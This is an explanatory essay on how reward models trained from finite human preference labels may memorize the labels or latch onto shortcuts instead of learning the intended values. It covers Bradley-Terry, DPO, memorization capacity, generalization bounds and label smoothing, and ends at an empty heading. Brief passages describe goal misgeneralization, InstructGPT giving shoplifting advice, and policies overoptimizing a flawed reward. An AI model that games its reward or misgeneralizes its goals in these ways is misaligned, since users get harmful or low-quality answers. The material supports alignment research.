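# Memorization Capacity and Learning Values from Finite Human Feedback

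## The question, and how models learn from preferences

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on human judgments. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Developers hope the chatbot will learn the standards behind these judgments, such as honesty, and apply them to new requests. But large neural networks can store far more information than any collection of such judgments contains, so a network can reproduce every judgment in its training data without learning the standards.

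In a hypothetical case, a company collects 10,000 pairs of answers, and its labelers mark the more honest answer in each pair. Honest answers tend to be longer because they include caveats, so the more honest answer is also the longer one in 9,700 pairs and the shorter one in the other 300. The company trains a network to score answers, and the network scores the marked answer higher in all 10,000 pairs. A network that scores answers by honesty would produce this result, but so would one that scores them by length and has memorized the 300 exceptions individually. Accuracy on the training pairs doesn't distinguish the two networks, and the difference matters only when the longer answer in a new pair is the less honest one.

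A "value" here is a rule for judging new cases. The company's 10,000 marks only record past judgments, so they don't determine how to judge pair 10,001. This definition is deliberately minimal and concerns only behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats goals the same way. It attributes a goal to a model when the model's behaviour amounts to carrying out that goal well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or has anything like a desire for it.

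### From judgments to a trained chatbot

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team began with GPT-3, which predicts the next word of internet text and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers on some 13,000 prompts.

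Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Every ranking was split into pairs (nine answers yield 36), and each pair, with its prompt and a label for the winner, makes one preference pair. The label carries little information. Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on RLHF, points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. One of his teaching examples, in *Lecture 2*, asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The winning answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains it, while the losing one trails off into "it's basically just physics". The winner is more accurate, more formal and four words longer, and the label doesn't show which of these properties earned the win.

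The team then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a six-billion-parameter version of their own language model, replacing the layer that picks words with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with labels they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

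P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeler would pick the Rayleigh answer 82 times in 100. Training adjusts the network to lower the Bradley-Terry loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. Here the loss is 0.20. If the labeler had picked the vague answer, the loss would have been 1.70 and the adjustment would have been larger.

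The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that adding a constant to all the scores, even a different constant for each prompt, does not change the fit. A score therefore shows only how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, not whether it is good. The formula is also an assumption about how people choose, which Lambert calls a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) still presents it as the common way to model pairwise preferences, alongside newer reward models that grade answers against written criteria.

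In the last stage the reward model takes over from the contractors. The language model, which researchers at this point call the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × (divergence of the policy from the starting model)

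Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The length-scoring network's stored exceptions would not help here, because every answer is new. The reward model's rule for scoring unfamiliar answers shapes the policy. If that rule is inaccurate, further training can raise the score while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

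Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward function r, the policy π that best solves the problem above takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by e^(r/β), then rescales so that they sum to one. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

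r(x, y) = β log [π(y given x) / π_start(y given x)] + β log Z(x)

The rescaling term Z takes a lot of computation, but it depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, Z cancels. One can then put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. These probabilities now define a reward model, so the policy could fit all 10,000 pairs of the opening case by relying on length and memorizing 300 exceptions, just as a separate reward model could.

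Whichever route developers take, the judgments come from particular people following particular instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to any broader notion of "human values". Whether the model learned those preferences is a separate question from whether they are the right ones.

### What counts as memorizing

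In ordinary speech, memorizing suggests a verbatim copy stored somewhere. The definition that matters for preference data turns on a counterfactual: would the network still get this example right if the example had been missing from its training data? Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, wrote this as a formula. For a training procedure A, a dataset S, and the example i with input x_i and correct label y_i:

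mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, training on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, training on S without example i]

Here, h is the trained network. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the initial weights, so repeated runs produce different networks. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, and gives 0.5 as an example.

Suppose training on the company's data tends to produce the length-scoring network. That network ranks an ordinary pair, in which the honest answer is longer, correctly whether or not the pair is in the data, so the pair's memorization value is near zero. It ranks any one of the 300 exceptions correctly perhaps 97 times in 100 when that pair is in the data and 10 times in 100 when it is not, for a value of 0.87. If training instead tends to produce the honesty-scoring network, the same rule covers the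 exceptions and the ordinary pairs, so the exceptions' values fall to near zero too. The company could therefore tell from the pattern of memorized pairs which network it had, if it checked what those pairs have in common. A low value alone doesn't show that the network learned a good rule, because the length-scoring network has low values on 9,700 pairs.

Computing this literally would mean retraining many times for every single example. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) introduced cheaper estimators that are essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out retraining. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, carried the idea over to preference pairs, with the Bradley-Terry probability of the correct label in place of a plain right or wrong:

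memorization of a pair = average P(correct label) with the pair in training − average P(correct label) without it

They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, leaving each pair out of 5 of them. They also held out whole users at a time, because one of a user's pairs can reveal that user's taste in the others. They warn that the estimates may vary a good deal, since each pair was left out only five times. Their findings resemble the made-up case fairly closely, including the role of length.

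### Three failures and the held-out test

Developers usually check a reward model on a held-out test set, which contains pairs from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. How informative a good score is depends on which failure they are worried about, and people often confuse three of them. The model may memorize individual examples. It may learn a shortcut, which is a feature, such as length, that correlates with human preference throughout the data although people do not value it. Or it may learn a value that leads to the right judgments in every situation the training data covers and the wrong ones elsewhere.

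A held-out test is a good way to detect memorized examples. Feldman proved that the average memorization value across a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new examples from the same source. This gap is common in practice. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. Lambert reports that developers typically train reward models for only one pass to avoid overfitting.

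The test measures how much a network has memorized, but not why. In the made-up case, the length-scoring network would get 100 percent on the training pairs and about 97 percent on new ones, while the honesty-scoring network would get 100 percent on both. That three-point difference would be a clear signal if labels were perfect, but they are not. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. If all their disagreement were random error, about one label in six would be wrong. The honesty rule would then score 83 percent on a held-out set and the length rule 81, and a developer who saw the 81 would have no way of knowing that 83 was possible. Both networks would also show a wide gap between training and test scores, because each would have had to memorize the wrong labels to fit them.

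Averages can also hide other kinds of failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that high held-out accuracy can coexist with systematic failure on one group of prompts or on a minority of raters.

Shortcuts are harder to catch because the held-out pairs contain the same coincidence as the training pairs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions. It had learned to use location and ignore shape, and the training pictures contained no evidence that shape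 was the intended feature.

Finding a shortcut requires deliberately breaking the coincidence. *DynaCF* (2026) does this for reward models by rewriting the preferred response to neutralize its length, formatting or tone without changing its content. It then measures how much the reward margin (the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's) changes, and whether the rejected response now scores higher. This works well for features that somebody already suspects are shortcuts.

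The remaining failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a standard example, in which a video-game agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level and getting the coin go together, and the agent learns to go to the end of the level, even though the feedback was correct every time. Shah and colleagues describe the general situation as two functions that both do well on the training data but differ on other data; which one training produces depends on the biases of the learning procedure and on chance.

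Shah and colleagues give InstructGPT as a possible example from RLHF. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. They suspect that most of its training questions were innocuous, and on innocuous questions "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But they caution that the labelers were told to put helpfulness first during training and may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model learned their preferences correctly.

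The line between a shortcut and a misgeneralized value is not sharp, and the definition that Geirhos and colleagues give would cover the coin as well. In practice, they differ in what it takes to find them. Someone who suspects a length shortcut can test for it by editing existing pairs, but finding a misgeneralized value requires thinking of a situation that the data lacks. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book its user's meetings in restaurants, when the intended rule was to book them wherever she preferred. A test set from 2019 would not have distinguished the two rules.

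Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models can differ when their held-out scores are similar. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, made five reward models from each, and trained all 25 on the same preference data. On held-out pairs from a dataset of helpful dialogue, the largest of these models averaged 69.2 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. The researchers then had the reward models pick the best of 16 new answers to a prompt. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must be between answers of nearly equal quality, but that cannot explain all of them, because reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen answer markedly lower scores than the model that had picked it.

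## How much a model can store compared with what the feedback contains

For decades, statisticians explained a model's success on new data by its limited capacity. A model that can represent only a few patterns is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck, so if it does fit them, it has probably found a pattern that also holds in new data. By this reasoning, a network with more adjustable weights (parameters) than training examples should do badly on new data, because it could have fitted anything. Large networks did well anyway, and a 2016 experiment showed limited capacity could not be the reason.

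In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network could then fit the labels only by memorizing them. Inception, an image network with 1.65 million parameters, got every random label right but scored 9.78 percent on new pictures, about chance. With the true labels, the same network also got every training picture right, and it scored between 86 and 89 percent on new ones. Training on the random labels took only modestly longer, with no change to the training settings. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network reached 95 percent accuracy on about a million random labels.

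This made the standard guarantees uninformative. One of them adds the training error to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. For a family that fits random labels perfectly, this measure is at its maximum, and the guarantee is only that the error is at most 100 percent. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. But it depends on the training algorithm and not on the labels, so it can't distinguish the network that scores 89 percent from the one that scores 10. The usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, didn't explain the difference either. They added a few points of accuracy, and Inception reached 86 percent without them.

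*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that older theory covers these results and that they are not peculiar to neural networks. Its running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial could pass through almost any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, the penalty makes the line the best fit. A large set of possible solutions does no harm if the fitting procedure favors simple ones. Whether training on preference data also favors certain solutions, and which ones, is a separate question from how much the model can store.

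### Measuring capacity in bits

A network's capacity and the information in a preference dataset can be compared by measuring both in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a label saying which of two responses is better holds at most one bit.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage by training small language models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens (the units in which language models read text), with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. A trained model gives each sequence a probability p, and a compression program that uses the model can write the sequence in −log₂ p bits. If this comes to 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604, because a random sequence has no pattern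 to learn. The researchers added up these savings for larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

Other tests give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of a country. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.8. To measure capacity, they trained small networks on division problems in modular arithmetic, with the correct answers replaced by random ones. They counted only the answer to each problem, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token of a sequence. A preference label is also a single answer attached to a given input, so 0.8 may be the better guide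 here.

Much smaller networks could suffice in theory. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, can memorize N labels with roughly √N parameters if the inputs are sufficiently distinct. For 57,900 labels, that would be about 240 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But storing arbitrary labels takes the same total number of bits regardless of the number of parameters, so each of the 240 parameters would need to hold about 240 bits. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits per parameter, and gradient descent fills only a fraction of those.

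None of these measurements concerns fine-tuning, which starts from a finished language model. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones, called the adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-text test on adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when training all the weights. Very small adapters on Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary pretrained models, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter, and these figures were still rising when training ended.

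The amount stored depended on where the adapters were placed as well as on their parameter count. With equal numbers of parameters, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Pretraining did not increase capacity. Once adapters could rescale the network's output, they stored slightly more on a frozen network with random weights than on a pretrained one. Tan and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already makes confident predictions about text, which an adapter has to override before it can store random data.

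### The comparison with preference labels

Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset for which about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. PRISM yields 57,900 preference pairs. They trained the main reward model from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1.2 billion parameters, using an adapter with 22.5 million parameters.

| Quantity | Bits |
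|---|---|
| Whole network, at 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.9 to 4.3 billion |
| Adapter, at 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter | 45 to 77 million |
| PRISM's preference labels | at most 57,900 |
| Signal in those labels, if 16 percent are wrong | about 21,000 |

The adapter alone could store the labels nearly 800 times over, and the whole network could store them at least 16,000 times over. These capacity figures are extrapolated from other models, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

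The count of 57,900 bits treats pairs that share answers as independent, which makes it too high. Four answers to the same prompt make six pairs, which count as six bits, but there are only 24 ways to rank four answers, so a ranking takes 4.6 bits. The count also leaves out how far apart the answers were scored, which makes it too low. PRISM's users scored answers from 1 to 100, and Verhoeven and colleagues used the size of the difference in training. Two such scores hold at most 13.3 bits, so all the pairs together hold at most 770,000 bits, which is still under 2 percent of the lower estimate of the adapter's capacity.

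InstructGPT's reward model could also store far more than its feedback contained. A ranking of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits, so the 33,000 rankings used to train the model contained at most 610,000 bits. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the model's six billion parameters could store almost five billion bits.

In pretraining, by contrast, the data contains far more information than the model can store. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) estimates that such text contains around one bit of information per token, which would total about 500 times the model's capacity. In experiments with ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to do better on new text. One theory they discuss is that a full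 model has to share information between examples to save space. If that is right, lack of space pushes a language model towards general patterns during pretraining, but it can't do so when the same model learns from 57,900 labels.

Capacity is only an upper limit, though, and the researchers who measured it trained for far longer than developers train reward models. Tan and colleagues passed the same 3,200 sequences through a Qwen2.5 adapter about 320 times. According to the formula that Song and Ye fitted to their results, a network needs about 15 passes to memorize random answers that fill 2 percent of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorize answers that fill half of it. Developers typically train a reward model for one pass, so its effective capacity must be well below the figures in the table.

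A few training passes may be enough for a model to memorize many preference labels. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers in a fine-tuning dataset and trained on it for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 of a number's 26.4 bits if the number appeared once in the dataset, and 18.9 if it appeared four times. A preference label holds at most one bit, although learning a label is a different task from learning to write out a number. Data can also repeat within a single pass. When nine answers are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, which may be why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in one pass over shuffled comparisons.

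The policy stores less during reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that common algorithms extract about one bit from each answer the policy writes, because they receive only a score. In the test with hidden numbers, adapters trained by reinforcement learning stored nothing, because the model almost never wrote the right number and so was rarely rewarded. Memorized feedback is therefore probably mostly in the reward model or, under DPO, in the policy itself.

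### How much of a label is signal

Labels contain mistakes as well as preferences, and agreement between annotators roughly indicates the proportion of mistakes. The 73 percent agreement among InstructGPT's labelers is typical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study of summaries, also reports 73 percent. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4 percent among experts who compared research reports. PRISM has no agreement figure because its users rated only the answers to their own prompts.

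Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that two annotators each miss it with probability e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73, which gives e ≈ 0.16

The information that remains in a label with this error rate is one bit minus the uncertainty that the errors introduce:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.36 bits

At this rate, PRISM's labels contain about 21,000 bits of signal and 37,000 bits of error. A network that fits every label has to store the 37,000 bits of error, even if it has learned exactly the intended values.

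Assuming that labelers' errors are independent is a strong assumption, but the study of summaries allows a partial check. Individual labelers agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three labelers did so 77 percent of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 79 percent, so the assumption is roughly correct. But the check can't detect mistakes that all annotators share. If they all overrate long answers, that error counts as agreement, and the true error rate is higher than 16 percent.

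The calculation also treats every disagreement as a mistake, although some people want different things. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a test that avoids this problem by comparing people's choices with their own earlier ones. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. By the formula above, this would mean that a person's choice fails to match their own preference 20 percent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between people arises because each person is inconsistent. Labels also carry less information when the pair is harder to judge. In the study of summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest, which corresponds to 0.23 and 0.49 bits per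 label.

### The Occam bound

The old guarantees failed because they depended on everything a network could have learned. The Occam bound, which Wilson presents in a general form, depends on what it did learn. It starts from a prior, which here means a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, that gives every possible rule a description in bits. Suppose training on n examples ends with a rule whose description takes k bits. Then, except with probability d,

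true error − training error ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

"True error" means the error on new labels from the same source.

The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). But training chooses the rule after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all rules at once. We therefore divide the permitted failure probability d among the rules, giving a rule of k bits the share d × 2^(−k). In a valid code, these shares add up to at most d. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to d × 2^(−k) and solving for ε gives the bound.

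With PRISM's 57,900 pairs and d = 0.05, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most 0.08. For 10,000 bits the limit is 0.24. For 57,900 bits, enough to list every label, it is 0.59, which is useless because a coin toss already achieves an error of 0.5. The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so even a network with a billion parameters gets a good guarantee if the rule it learns has a short description.

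The size of k then depends on the prior. A pretrained model exists before the preference data does, so its weights can be part of the code, and k has to cover only the change that fine-tuning makes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this approach for reinforcement learning, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses it for models that classify chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. In one configuration, Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, by training only 32 numbers. Rounded to two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. The scaling factors needed to reconstruct them took another 512 bits, but the researchers replaced those factors with a single shared one of 16 bits, which brought the total to 80.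 Across five classifiers and four datasets, the complexity of the change affected the strength of the guarantee more than the size of the underlying model did.

Such small changes were enough because these classifiers were already good at a closely related task. Adding values that the pretrained model does not already represent would take more bits.

Because some labels are wrong, the bound is lower for a model that does not fit them all. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule captures the annotators' real preferences and so disagrees with the 16 percent of labels that are mistaken. Its true error is at most 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. A network that fits every label has zero training error, but it needs about 37,000 bits for the mistaken labels alone, so its bound is 0.47.

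The bound assumes independent examples, but PRISM's pairs come from only 27,200 exchanges, each with its own set of answers, and about 1,400 people. Counting exchanges as the independent units raises the bound for a rule of 1,000 bits from 0.08 to 0.11, and counting people raises it to 0.50, which is nearly useless. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large value does not show that a network will fail.

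In the example of the company with 10,000 pairs, the more honest answer was the longer one in all but 300. A rule that goes by length and lists the 300 exceptions needs about 1,940 bits for the list. The bound on its error rate for new pairs is 0.26, though it would get only 3 percent of them wrong. Scoring by honesty is simpler than this rule if the prior can express honesty in fewer than about 1,940 bits. But the simplest rule may be length without any exceptions, which gets 3 percent of the training pairs wrong and has an excellent guarantee on new pairs from the same source. The bound only covers agreement with future labels, so it doesn't protect against a shortcut that works for those labels too.

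### What a perfect fit is evidence of

Having enough capacity to memorize its feedback does not mean that a reward model has merely memorized it. In Song and Ye's experiments, networks with capacity well above what they needed to store the whole training set learned the rule for division straight away, with no period in which they knew only the training answers. Song and Ye had expected networks to memorize first and generalize later as soon as they had room for the whole set. This delay appeared only in larger networks, starting at roughly the size where memorizing an equal amount of random data became faster than learning the rule. Extra capacity still mattered, because larger networks memorized faster.

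A perfect fit also doesn't show that the reward model has learned the right values, just as it didn't for the company's two networks. If training would reach 100 percent whether or not the model had learned those values, then by Bayes' rule, reaching 100 percent doesn't change the odds that the model has learned them.

Memorizing wrong labels does not prevent a network from learning from the correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new pictures fell only gradually as the share of random labels grew.

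Evidence about what a network has learned has to come from inputs it has not seen. Comparing the answers of several networks trained on the same data can provide such evidence without further labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same data from different random starting weights. With true labels, the networks largely agreed about new pictures. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures, but disagreed more and more on new ones as each became more confident. Such disagreement is a sign that the data did not determine the rule, and the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared disagreed a good deal in this way. Agreement is weaker evidence, because 20 reward models that all score by length would also agree.

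## How the preference loss produces extreme rewards from few comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss pushes a reward model that can store every label to score the winner of a lone comparison far above the loser, even though one comparison is weak evidence and a slightly higher score would record the same label. If training runs long enough, a pair that labelers compared once can end up with a far larger reward margin than a pair they compared a thousand times with mixed results.

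### Why margins keep growing

Write Δ for the reward margin, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The loss on one pair and its slope are:

loss = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

slope = −(1 − sigmoid(Δ))

The slope is negative at every Δ, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, even if the model already ranks the pair correctly. The size of the slope, 1 − sigmoid(Δ), is the probability the model still gives to the rejected answer being the preferred one. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.18 at 1.5 and 0.007 at 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as hard-example mining, since pairs the model ranks correctly and confidently have almost no effect on further training.

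That small remaining effect adds up. Suppose gradient descent could move one pair's margin independently of all the others, in very small steps. Starting from zero, the margin Δ at time t would satisfy Δ + e^Δ = t + 1, so it would never stop growing, but its growth would slow drastically. It would reach 1 after 2.7 units of time, 5 after 152, and 10 after about 22,000.

The same holds for a whole dataset if some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly. Doubling all the scores then doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss, so the loss has no finite minimum. Both of the company's networks, the one that scores by honesty and the one that scores by length with 300 memorized exceptions, could keep lowering their loss in this way. (The relative sizes of the scores can still settle into a pattern as they grow, and that pattern depends on gradient descent.)

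The margin Δ stops growing when labels conflict. If labelers compare the same two answers 100 times and prefer the first answer in 73 of them, the upward and downward pushes on Δ balance where sigmoid(Δ) = 0.73, at a margin of about 1. But preference datasets rarely repeat a comparison, so nearly every label has no conflicting label to balance it. If 16 percent of labels are wrong, as agreement between labelers suggests, the right margin for a typical pair is log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7, and the loss pushes every margin past that.

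A model's margins can be too large without reducing its accuracy. Suppose a model ranks new pairs as well as possible, matching 84 percent of the labels, but gives every pair a margin of 10. Each label that contradicts its ranking adds about 10 to the total loss, so the average loss is 1.6. The same rankings with margins of 1.7 would have an average loss of 0.44, and giving every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.69. A developer who tracks only accuracy on held-out pairs will therefore miss severe overfitting that the loss would reveal.

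### The three-option example

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces the problem to three options and gives each its own adjustable score, without a neural network. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so option 1 beats either of the others with probability 0.73. They compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

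Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons with option 2, so the fitted reward difference between them is log(731/269), almost exactly the true value of 1. Option 3 appears in only one comparison, against option 1. With probability 0.73 option 1 wins, and the fitted reward of option 3 falls without limit. That estimate is also wrong, but it does little harm because option 1 still ranks first. With probability 0.27 option 3 wins, and its fitted reward rises without limit. This comparison makes up only about 0.1% of the data, but no other comparison limits option 3's fitted reward.

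A policy trained on these rewards would choose option 3 every time, however strong the penalty for leaving the starting model. The policy gets much worse long before the scores become infinite. Suppose training stops when option 3 is 5 points above option 1, the policy starts with equal probabilities, and the penalty strength β is 1. The best policy under these rewards picks option 3 99 percent of the time, and the average true reward drops from 0.33 under the starting policy to less than 0.01.

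Zhu and colleagues generalized the example in a theorem. For any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which fully fitted rewards have at least a 9 percent chance of predicting new labels arbitrarily badly. In the proof, each of the n comparisons has a 1/n chance of being the rare one. The rare comparison then occurs exactly once with probability of at least 0.36, and when it does, its label is wrong with probability above 0.26. The product of these probabilities is at least 0.09. Failure is more likely with more options. If 20 inferior options are each compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 99.8 percent.

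More data doesn't help in this construction, because the rare comparison's share of the dataset shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones, by a standard result in statistics. The outcome depends on how often each option appears, and in language data almost every answer appears in only a few comparisons. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), on ranking players, also attributes severe failures of the ordinary model to scarce comparisons.

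A neural network's score for one answer depends on what it has learned from others, unlike a table that stores each score separately. This can make the rewards less extreme. A network with hundreds of times the capacity it needs could behave like a table, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### Replacing hard labels with soft ones

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as training proceeds. Each label starts at 1, meaning certainty that the labeler's choice is better. After every pass through the data (an epoch), the algorithm mixes in the model's own prediction:

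new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × model's probability for the labeler's choice

With language models, they set b to 0.7. If the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.6 after the first pass, the label becomes 0.72. The loss on that pair then reaches its minimum at a finite margin of 0.94.

The method relies on scores moving faster when they have more comparisons behind them. In the three-option example, the thousand comparisons quickly bring the score difference between options 1 and 2 close to its true value, before their labels have softened much. The lone comparison moves option 3's score so slowly that the comparison's label reaches the model's prediction before the score has moved far. Once the label and the prediction agree, that comparison has no further effect.

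Zhu and colleagues tested this on small problems with 10 and 20 options and only 60 comparisons. The loss on new comparisons eventually rose with ordinary training but fell until convergence with soft labels. They used only one random seed, so the result is only an illustration.

Their tests with language models are more informative. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the source of true preferences, to relabel the pairs in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, but the loss with soft labels kept falling. For each method, they chose the reward model with the lowest validation loss and trained a small policy against it. The policy's true reward began to decline within a few thousand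 steps under the ordinary reward model but continued to rise under the one trained with soft labels.

On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training barely reduced test accuracy, yet the policies still differed significantly in true reward. Small differences in a reward model's test results can therefore accompany larger differences in the behaviour it produces. The tests have two limitations. The relabeling followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which human labelers do not. The researchers also found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each pass, so part of the benefit may come from a kind of early stopping.

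### How repeated answers overfitted InstructGPT's reward model

OpenAI had run into the problem in 2022, when InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass over shuffled comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since the same answer can appear in up to eight separate updates during that pass.

The ranking also makes those repeated updates consistent. The best of nine answers wins all eight of its comparisons, so eight updates at different moments raise its score and none lowers it. Because it never loses, no comparison limits how high its score can go. After the first few updates, the network can lower its loss by recognizing that particular text, without learning what made it better than the others.

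Batching the comparisons by prompt solved this because the network then processes each of the nine answers once and computes all 36 comparisons before its weights are updated. Familiarity with an answer from one comparison therefore can't affect the next. Batching also took much less computation, and both accuracy and loss on validation data improved considerably. Ouyang and colleagues also averaged the loss over each prompt's comparisons. As Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this averaging also keeps a prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) from outweighing one with four answers (six pairs).

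Even with batching by prompt, validation loss clearly worsened when Ouyang and colleagues trained for several epochs. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step without showing the network any text again. This suggests that repeating the data increased validation loss more than the total weight movement did.

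### What current recipes do

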